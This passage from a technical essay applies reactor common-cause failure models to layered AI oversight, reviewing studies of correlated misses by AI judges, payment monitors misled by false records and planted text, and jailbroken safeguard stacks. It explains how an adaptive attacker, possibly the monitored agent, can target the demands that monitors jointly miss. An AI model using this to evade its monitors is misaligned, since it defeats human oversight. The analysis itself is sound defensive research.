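The most direct solution is to give every combination of components its own probability. In the basic parameter model's formula for judge A's miss rate, 2*Q*₂ becomes *Q*_AB + *Q*_AC, and the two terms no longer have to be equal. For the three Claude judges, the counts are:

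| Judges that missed the action | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Only Haiku | 21 |
| Only Opus | 5 |
| Only Sonnet | 34 |
| Haiku and Opus | 3 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 20 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 21 |
| All three | 32 |

These seven numbers give the right answer whichever judge the operator drops. But *m* layers need 2ᵐ − 1 probabilities, which is 31 for five layers and 1,023 for ten. Most of them would have to be estimated from one or two events, or from none.

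Two other models reduce the number of estimates by considering why components fail. O'Connor proposed both in a doctoral dissertation, *A General Cause Based Methodology for Analysis of Dependent Failures*. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues compared them for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (2021).

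#### The partial alpha factor model

This model lets the analyst leave out causes that the components in a particular system do not share. It sorts past failure events by the coupling factor through which each one could have spread. For coupling factor *i*,

- γᵢ is the fraction of all failure events that could have spread through it (this γ is unrelated to the MGL one);
- αₖ,ᵢ is the fraction of those events in which exactly *k* components failed.

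The analyst then adds up the terms for the coupling factors that the components do share:

α′ₖ = Σ γᵢ · αₖ,ᵢ, for *k* of 2 or more.

The remainder, α′₁, is the fraction of events in which one component fails alone.

Ma, Knudsen and colleagues illustrate this with 184 events in which diesel generators failed to start. For simplicity, they treat every generator as one of a pair.

| Cause group | Failure events | Both generators failed | γᵢ | α₂,ᵢ |
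|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 100 | 2 | 0.543 | 0.020 |
| Design | 24 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.042 |
| Environment | 7 | 0 | 0.038 | 0 |
| Human | 40 | 1 | 0.217 | 0.025 |
| Other | 13 | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |

If two generators share all five coupling factors, the terms add up to 0.022, the same as the ordinary alpha factor. If they have separate maintenance crews and procedures, the analyst can leave out the human term, which reduces α′₂ to 0.016.

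An AI operator might want to do the same for two judges with different base models, by leaving out the term for a shared base model. This is risky because the calculation assumes that a cause cannot spread without the listed coupling factor, and the DeepSeek results show that models from different vendors still tend to miss the same actions. The operator would also need to know the cause of each miss.

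Reactor analysts also have trouble sorting failures by cause. The 434 common-cause events in the NRC's database fall under 16 causes and 11 coupling factors, which do not match one to one. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues suggested the five broad groups in the table because finer ones would be mostly empty. They still preferred this model to its rival, largely because it fits existing software. But the model assumes all components have the same failure rate, so it cannot combine a rule engine and a judge with different miss rates.

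#### The general dependency model

The other model does allow unequal components. It describes each cause *i* with three parameters:

- *Q*_E,ᵢ is the chance that a harmful condition, such as flooding, is present at a component;
- *p*ᵢ is the component's *fragility*, the chance that it fails when the condition is present;
- ηᵢ is the strength of the coupling, the chance that a condition at one component is also present at the others.

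A component's total failure rate is approximately the sum of *p*ᵢ*Q*_E,ᵢ over all causes. Two components can have different fragilities, *p*_A,ᵢ and *p*_B,ᵢ. If they respond independently once the condition is present, the chance that one shared occurrence defeats both is

*p*_A,ᵢ · *p*_B,ᵢ · ηᵢ · *Q*_E,ᵢ.

For layers that read the same action, η is 1 for any feature of that action, and the layers differ only in their fragilities. For example, the condition might be that an action belongs to the external collection, which was true of 87 of Yang's 560 demands. The rule engine missed just over half of these and Haiku missed about a tenth, so the formula predicts about five joint misses from this condition, compared with the seven that occurred.

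Ma, Knudsen and colleagues judged the model impractical for reactors. It needs a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that their software could not solve, and some of its parameters may be impossible to observe. Plant records describe failures, but they rarely show how often a harmful condition was present and caused none. (Anyone using their report should also note that its formula for estimating η repeats the one for *Q*_E, apparently by mistake. By the definition, η should be the share of occurrences that affected several components.)

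AI operators are in a better position because they can label the features of every test action and count how often each layer misses actions with a given feature. The model will still underestimate joint misses if the layers share a weakness to some feature that nobody labeled.

### Software that belongs to several groups

Digital control systems in reactors raise a related problem, since one component can share its software with some components and its inputs with others. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) studies a system that shuts down a reactor automatically. Eight processors compare sensor readings with safety limits. All eight run identical software, but they work in four pairs, and each pair reads its own sensors. Each processor therefore belongs to a group of eight that share software and a group of two that share sensors.

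The usual models handle this badly. An alpha factor analysis of the eight and another of the pair can give different probabilities for the same joint failure, or count it twice. Shorthill and colleagues instead used a version of the beta factor model that gives each group *w* its own fraction:

- P(every member of group *w* fails together) = β_*w* · *Q*ₜ
- P(one component fails alone) = (1 − Σβ_*w*) · *Q*ₜ

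Few records of software failures were available, so each β came from a checklist related to the one in IEC 61508 and adapted for software. The checklist gives the most weight to the diversity of the software and the similarity of its inputs. The scores gave a β of 0.429 for all eight processors and 0.568 for each pair.

The β values for a processor's two groups add up to 0.997, so its software would fail alone in only 0.3% of cases. That looks too low compared with another set of processors in the same system, which vote on the first set's results. The voting processors all have the same software and inputs, so they should be at least as prone to shared failures. But they belong to only one group, with a β of 0.568, so the model implies that they fail alone in 43% of cases. The first set looks more dependent simply because its processors belong to two groups.

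One way to avoid this is to read 0.568 as the fraction of failures that a processor shares with its partner for any reason. Causes that affect the group of eight account for 0.429 of that 0.568, leaving 0.139 for causes that affect only the pair. The processor would then fail alone in 43% of cases, like the voting processors.

Overlapping groups are also likely in AI oversight. A judge might share a base model with one layer, a prompt with another and a source document with a third. The method could represent all three groups, but an operator would have to check that the fractions don't count the same misses twice. The method also requires every member of a group to have the same miss rate. The 19 actions that all four of Yang's judges missed are 23% of an average Claude judge's misses but 35% of GPT-5.5's, so no single β is right for all four.

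### Which monitors fail, as well as how many

A recent test of AI payment approval shows how much can depend on a layer's inputs. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026), four small open-weight models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) checked proposed payments. Each model ran three times, once with only the supplier's invoice, once with only the company's own vendor record and once with only the supplier's online portal, which made twelve monitors. Some tests included a false record or planted text. A monitor could approve a fraudulent payment (a miss) or refuse a correct one (a false alarm).

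Wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals affected different sets of monitors. In 99.9% of 3,120 tests with a fraudulent payment, any monitors that wrongly approved it had all read the same source. Wrongful refusals depended on how susceptible each model was to planted text, and could affect eight to ten of the twelve monitors across all three sources. Ministral was susceptible to all 38 planted texts aimed at particular models, Qwen to 17, Llama to 9 and Gemma to none.

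Zanolini also tested larger models, each reading the three sources in turn. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored the planted texts reused from the small-model tests, and Gemini 4 Argon ignored them with one exception. DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as susceptible as the much smaller Qwen model, so size does not reliably predict susceptibility.

The study's design explains part of the pattern for wrongful approvals, because a false invoice cannot mislead a monitor that never sees it. The results for planted text are more informative, because all twelve monitors could see the text and it almost never led any of them to approve a fraud. The study also provides little evidence about ordinary misses, like those in Yang's data, since no monitor approved any of the 20 fraudulent payments that came without a false record or planted text.

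#### Two approvals can be better than four

Suppose a false invoice leads all four monitors that read invoices to approve a fraudulent payment. In another case, planted text makes ten monitors refuse a correct payment, and the two that still approve it have read different sources. Any minimum number of approvals low enough to allow the correct payment, which has two, also allows the fraudulent one, which has four. A rule that requires approvals from two monitors that read different sources stops the fraudulent payment and allows the correct one.

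A standard common-cause model would record only that four of the twelve monitors missed the fraud. It would then divide the probability of four monitors missing equally among the 495 possible sets of four. Only the three sets in which all four monitors read the same source matter here.

Zanolini first noticed the difference between the two errors in a pilot study. The main study tested preregistered hypotheses on new payments and planted texts. The two-source rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best voting rule, which gave more weight to monitors that had been more accurate, blocked 7.4%. Both approved 0.1% of frauds. A simple majority vote blocked 57% of correct payments.

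The advantage over voting was similar or larger when Zanolini divided the tests in four other ways. When the test data contained only planted texts aimed at a model that the training data had left out, the advantage fell to between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points and exceeded the registered threshold of 5 points in only one of four cases.

The choice of rule also makes little difference when all the monitors are equally susceptible to the planted texts. With Opus and Astra, which the texts did not affect, every rule that required approvals from two of the three sources worked perfectly. With three DeepSeek monitors, no rule worked well, and even the best blocked about a third of correct payments.

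#### The registered test that failed

Zanolini also wanted to know whether any rule could be right in every case tested. Let *M* be the full set of monitors, *A* any set that can be led to approve a fraud together, and *R* any set that can be led to refuse a correct payment together. A rule that is always right can exist only if

*A* ∪ *R* ≠ *M*, for every choice of *A* and *R*.

In other words, for any set of monitors that could wrongly approve a payment and any set that could wrongly refuse one, at least one monitor must be in neither set. Otherwise, exactly the same monitors could approve a correct payment and a fraud, and nobody could tell the two apart from the verdicts.

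The twelve monitors failed this test. One planted text made ten of them refuse correct payments. The other two had both read the invoice, so a false invoice could lead both to approve a fraud. Zanolini reported this as a negative result for the pool, as decided in advance.

Adding a thirteenth monitor, a simple rule engine that compared each payment with the vendor record, restored the condition for everything tested. Planted text cannot persuade a rule engine, so it still approved the correct payments, and the approvals again came from two sources. The two-source rule then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best voting rule. A rule engine would be less useful for judging contract clauses or code changes, which have no fixed fields to compare.

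The same monitors can be grouped by source or by susceptibility to planted text. An operator would group them by source to estimate how often they miss frauds together, and by susceptibility to estimate how often they raise false alarms together, so each estimate needs its own set of sharing fractions.

The results come from one invented payment task in which the three records were independent by design, but real records may not be independent. If a company fills in its vendor record by copying details from the supplier's portal, a false entry in the portal will also appear in the vendor record, and an operator who counts them as two sources will overestimate the protection they give.

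## Hard inputs and attackers who adapt

Layers can have different designs, vendors and sources of information and still miss the same demands, because some demands are hard for almost any check. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much joint failure this causes. They studied systems in which several teams each write a program to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output. For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the fraction of programs failing on *x*, out of all those such teams might write. In oversight, θ(*x*) is the difficulty of demand *x*, or the chance that a randomly chosen layer misses it.

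If the layers are built separately, two of them both miss demand *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over all demands gives

P(both miss) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the usual product of the two miss rates. The second measures how much difficulty varies between demands, and it can't be negative. Layers that share only their demands therefore fail together at a higher rate than that product, unless every demand is equally hard.

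The varying-difficulty calculation that came so close for Yang's judges rests on the same assumption.

### How β changes with the traffic

Suppose three layers each miss 1% of easy demands and 50% of hard ones, and their misses are independent within each class. The table shows what happens as hard demands become more common.

| Hard demands | Per-layer miss rate | β | γ | α₃ | All three miss | Product of the miss rates |
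|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.00003 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.13% | 0.0003% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.63% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 10.8% | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 2.5% | 0.13% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The layers are the same in every row. When just one demand in a hundred is hard, β rises from 0.02 to 0.26 and the product of the miss rates is almost 400 times too low. In the last row all demands are equally hard, so the layers are independent again and multiplying their miss rates gives the correct result. But β is highest in that row, because layers that each miss half of all demands will share most of their misses by chance.

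So β, γ and α depend on the mix of demands as well as on the layers. If an operator measured them when 1% of demands were hard, and updated only the miss rate after that share rose to 20%, the operator would predict that 0.9% of demands get past all three layers. The true rate would be 2.5%. A change of mix may also partly explain why sharing fractions transferred poorly between Yang's collections.

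Fixing the easy misses also raises β, as in the earlier example of better prompts. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off, where debugging makes each version more reliable but can make the versions less diverse.

### Layers with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to layers from a single population, which all find the same demands hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the formula for two layers becomes

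P(both miss) = *Q*_A · *Q*_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose 10% of demands are hard for layer A and a different 10% are hard for layer B, with the same miss rates as before, 50% on hard demands and 1% on the rest. Each layer misses 5.9% of demands. Multiplying the two layers' miss rates suggests that 0.35% of demands get past both, but the actual figure is 0.11%, because each layer catches 99% of the demands that are hard for the other. If the same 10% were hard for both layers, 2.5% of demands would get past both.

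Layers can therefore, in principle, protect better than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) say in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that there is no clear guide to how much a different method will help. They criticise designers who treat the use of different languages or platforms as proof that common failures cannot happen.

### Twenty-seven students and 48 AI-written programs

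Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence in software, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities to each write a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases.

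Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But several programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight of them failed. When the students said which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, their answers were similar, as we would expect from the difficulty model.

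Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200-test screen. On a million cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

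The failures were concentrated in two of the specification's 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same cases. Many of these 121 pairs combined programs written with different coding tools or in different languages.

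Voting still helped on average. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. These means somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because more than half of the single-program mean comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, and any two sound programs can outvote it. The worst groups still failed 419 times, presumably because at least two of their programs contained the same mistake about the circle.

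In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit when they tested programs from 12 language models on 224 problems. A vote among five programs raised the proportion of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, voting delivered less than 30% of the expected gain. The calculation treats all tests of a program as equally hard, so some of the shortfall may come from difficult tests. To limit this effect, they also analysed tests of unusual and ordinary inputs separately.

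### Difficulty or a shared weakness?

The mistake about the circle shows that this distinction is blurred. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, a case is difficult if many programs fail on it, so a case that triggers a misconception shared by many language models counts as difficult. Yet the same case is easy for any program that uses the right circle.

Yang tried to separate the two for AI judges. For each pair of judges, Yang scored each harmful action's difficulty as the fraction of the other layers that missed it. Yang then calculated how much of the pair's excess joint misses these scores could explain. Excess joint misses are those beyond the number predicted by multiplying the two judges' miss rates.

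| Layers used to score difficulty | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% | 61.8% |
| The other two judges and the rule engine | 31.8% | 48.1% |

Including the rule engine lowers the share because its misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a language model. Neither version is clearly right. If all four judges have the same gap from training, the other two judges' misses will make that gap look like difficulty, and the share will be too high. But two judges can produce only three scores (neither missed, one did, both did), so many actions that differ in difficulty get the same score, which tends to make the share too low. Yang concludes that the data can't settle the share, and that the unexplained part isn't evidence of a shared mechanism.

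Yang also tested whether judges fail together because disguised commands fool language models in general. If so, judges should miss disguised commands together more often than plainly written ones. In 11 of 12 comparisons, pairs of judges were instead less likely to miss a disguised action together, although only two of the differences were statistically significant. For the narrower definition of a disguise, which covered 65 of the 560 actions, each pair had at most three joint misses, so the test could rule out only a strong effect.

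An operator doesn't need to separate the two causes to estimate how often the layers will fail together on similar traffic, because the counts include failures from both. The distinction matters more when the operator is deciding what to add. The rule engine caught most of the actions that all three Claude judges missed, so those actions were hard for these language models but not for every kind of check.

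### Three meanings of joint failure

Yang's study had no attacker who adapted to the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured joint failure with one. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight chat model with weak safety training:

- two filters that look at the text of a request;
- a separate guard model;
- two detectors that read the chat model's internal activity;
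- a cautionary system prompt;
- a method that takes a vote over several altered copies of the request.

An automated attacker then tried to get the chat model to carry out 100 harmful behaviours, adapting to each safeguard separately. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every attack three times from independent starting points. They argue that "joint failure" can mean three different things in such a test:

- **Same behaviour:** the attacker can obtain the same harmful behaviour past each safeguard, perhaps with a different prompt for each.
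- **Same input:** two safeguards miss the same prompt.
- **Assembled stack:** the attacker gets past all the safeguards working together.

The counts *n*ₖ measure how often safeguards miss the same prompt, which can differ greatly from how much they overlap in the behaviours an attacker can obtain. Two safeguards overlap completely in behaviours if an attacker can get every behaviour past each of them separately, even if no single prompt gets past both.

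#### Same behaviour

The guard model blocked almost everything, so its correlations with the other safeguards were close to zero. The correlations among the other six safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. For comparison, when the attacker made independent runs against the chat model with no safeguard, the successes in two runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards exceeded this average, by at most 0.026, while the three comparisons behind the average differed by up to 0.094. The experiment therefore gives no sign that any pair of safeguards has a shared weakness that raises its correlation above the level found with no safeguard.

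Much of the correlation arose because some behaviours were easier to obtain from the unprotected model than others. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for this, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. The reduction was only 34% on Llama 2, a chat model with stronger safety training, and 48% with a second type of attack. Their measure of difficulty has an advantage over Yang's because it doesn't use any safeguard's misses. However, it reflects how hard a behaviour is to obtain from the chat model, not how hard a prompt is to detect.

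#### Same input

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested every safeguard on the same 800 prompts. Two safeguards blocked nothing and passed every prompt to the chat model, so both "failed" whenever it gave a harmful answer. Their failures therefore had a correlation of 1, and β for the pair would also be 1, which an analyst could mistake for evidence of a powerful common cause.

Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend running the unprotected model on the same prompts as a control. This is necessary even when a detector has a high block rate. On Llama 2, one detector blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but almost all of those would have failed without the detector.

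#### Assembled stack

With the guard model in place, attacks on the full stack succeeded too rarely for a useful comparison, so the main results come from the other six safeguards. There are three figures for how often an attacker gets past all six:

- Multiplying their separate failure rates gives 14%.
- Counting the behaviours on which all six failed in separate attacks gives 47%.
- Attacking the assembled stack gives 57%.

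The second figure already allows for overlap between the safeguards but is still too low. The best of the six safeguards let through 65%, so the other five added little. On Llama 2, the estimate from separate attacks was 1.3%, but the measured rate was 6.3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but some of it probably comes from chance differences between attack runs. With no safeguard, the attacker succeeded on 74% of behaviours. Two such runs with a correlation of 0.62 would both succeed on only about 67%, so combining separate runs lowers the estimate by seven points even with no safeguards to interact. The gaps were about the same size, seven to nine points, for the four pairs of safeguards that they attacked as small stacks.

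Interactions between safeguards are easier to see in the false alarms. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of a set of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the assembled stack refused 83%. Some safeguards change the text the chat model receives, which can make the model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. None of the ratio models can represent this, because they assume that a layer behaves the same way alone and in a stack.

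The guard model's effectiveness also depended on the attacker. It cut the first attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attacker got past the guard model 19% of the time, despite trying about a thirtieth as many prompts and doing much worse than the first against every other safeguard. Both chat models are small and several years old, so these rates shouldn't be applied to current systems. But the result shows that a safeguard's measured miss rate can be several times too low for an attacker it wasn't tested against.

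### The objection from intelligent opponents

After the online magazine Foom published an article about Dung and Mai's work on shared failure modes, a reader objected to the whole approach. The reader argued that correlations between failures don't matter when an intelligent adversary can cause failures that would not normally coincide to happen together. The reader thought the analysis might help with current AI systems, but not with much more powerful ones. The article's author accepted the criticism.

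Alotaibi and Ahmed raise a similar problem for reliability models in general. These models assume that demands come from a fixed, possibly unknown distribution, as Eckhardt and Lee state explicitly. In security, an opponent chooses the demands and can change them after learning what the layers miss. That opponent could be the agent the layers are supposed to watch.

In the example with easy and hard demands, 0.13% of demands get past all three layers if 1% are hard. An attacker who can recognise hard demands will send only those, and will get 12.5% of them through, about a hundred times the operator's estimate. After ten different hard demands, the chance that at least one has got through is 74%.

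Only 2 of 560 harmful actions got past all five of Yang's layers. An attacker who tried similar actions at random would need about 190 attempts for an even chance of getting one through, but an attacker who knew which two actions the layers had missed might need only one attempt. Yang warns that an operator facing an adaptive attacker can't rely on the near-independence of the rule engine and the judges, since anyone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

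### What the counts can still tell a defender

Littlewood and Strigini offer the best reply, although they were writing about intrusion detectors, before anyone used language models as judges. They point out that even a deliberate attack can be uncertain to the defender, who doesn't know what will come next. Probabilities can express that uncertainty, but an estimate from old data may still be inaccurate.

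Their more practical suggestion is to measure miss rates separately for each type of attack. For two layers, A and B,

P(both miss) ≤ Σ P(type *i*) · min(*Q*_A,ᵢ, *Q*_B,ᵢ),

because two layers can't both miss an attack more often than the better one misses it. Attackers control how common each type is. But a weighted average can't be larger than its largest term, so an operator can find the worst type and use that as a limit for any mix of the types tested.

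Here is an invented example. An operator has judge A and can afford one more layer, either judge B or a rule engine.

| | Ordinary attacks | Disguised attacks | Today's mix (95% ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A misses | 5% | 40% | 6.8% |
| Judge B misses | 5% | 50% | 7.3% |
| Rule engine misses | 60% | 5% | 57% |
| A and B both miss, if independent within each type | 0.25% | 20% | 1.2% |
| A and the rule engine both miss, if independent within each type | 3% | 2% | 3.0% |

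The rule engine gives better protection than judge B against an attacker who adapts, although judge B looks like the better choice on today's mix. The rule engine misses more than half of today's attacks. If attackers switch entirely to disguised attacks, however, 20% of them will get past both judges A and B, or as many as 40% if the judges' misses overlap completely. Pairing judge A with the rule engine instead keeps the joint miss rate at 3% or below for any mix of the two attack types, and at no more than 5% even with complete overlap.

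In what Littlewood and Strigini call *tailored diversity*, each new layer should be especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. If the existing layers share a weakness, the operator can use it to decide where to add a layer of a different kind.

Yang's counts illustrate the benefit, though without an adaptive attacker. Adding the fourth judge to each possible group of three caught 22 missed actions in total, while adding the rule engine caught 86. Ghanem (2026) argues similarly in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that deterministic tools and formal proofs in software security can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover.

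Using layers that differ from each other can also make an attack take more work. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an attacker has to guess a strong password for each of several servers, repeating the work each time. If all the servers have the same back door, an attacker who finds it once can get into all of them.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. The limit covers only the types the operator has tested, and attackers can invent new ones. They can also search within a type for the cases a layer handles worst, so the miss rates in the table aren't fixed either. Ghanem adds that an attacker who learns the contents of a test set can optimise against it. Operators should therefore keep their test sets confidential, change them regularly, and repeat the measurements whenever a model changes.

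The common-cause models give useful forecasts only when nobody is choosing demands to defeat the layers. They can be useful for an agent's honest mistakes, for example, provided that the mix of tasks stays much the same. A joint miss rate measured on a fixed test set is likely to be too low for an adaptive attacker, who can concentrate on whatever works.

Comparisons between layers are more reliable, but mainly when they show that layers fail together. If two layers often miss the same demands when nobody is trying to defeat them, an attacker can exploit that gap, but an attacker may still find a gap in layers that rarely do. An operator can therefore use counts for each type of attack to choose the next layer, but has to test the whole stack against a capable, adaptive attacker to learn how much protection it gives.
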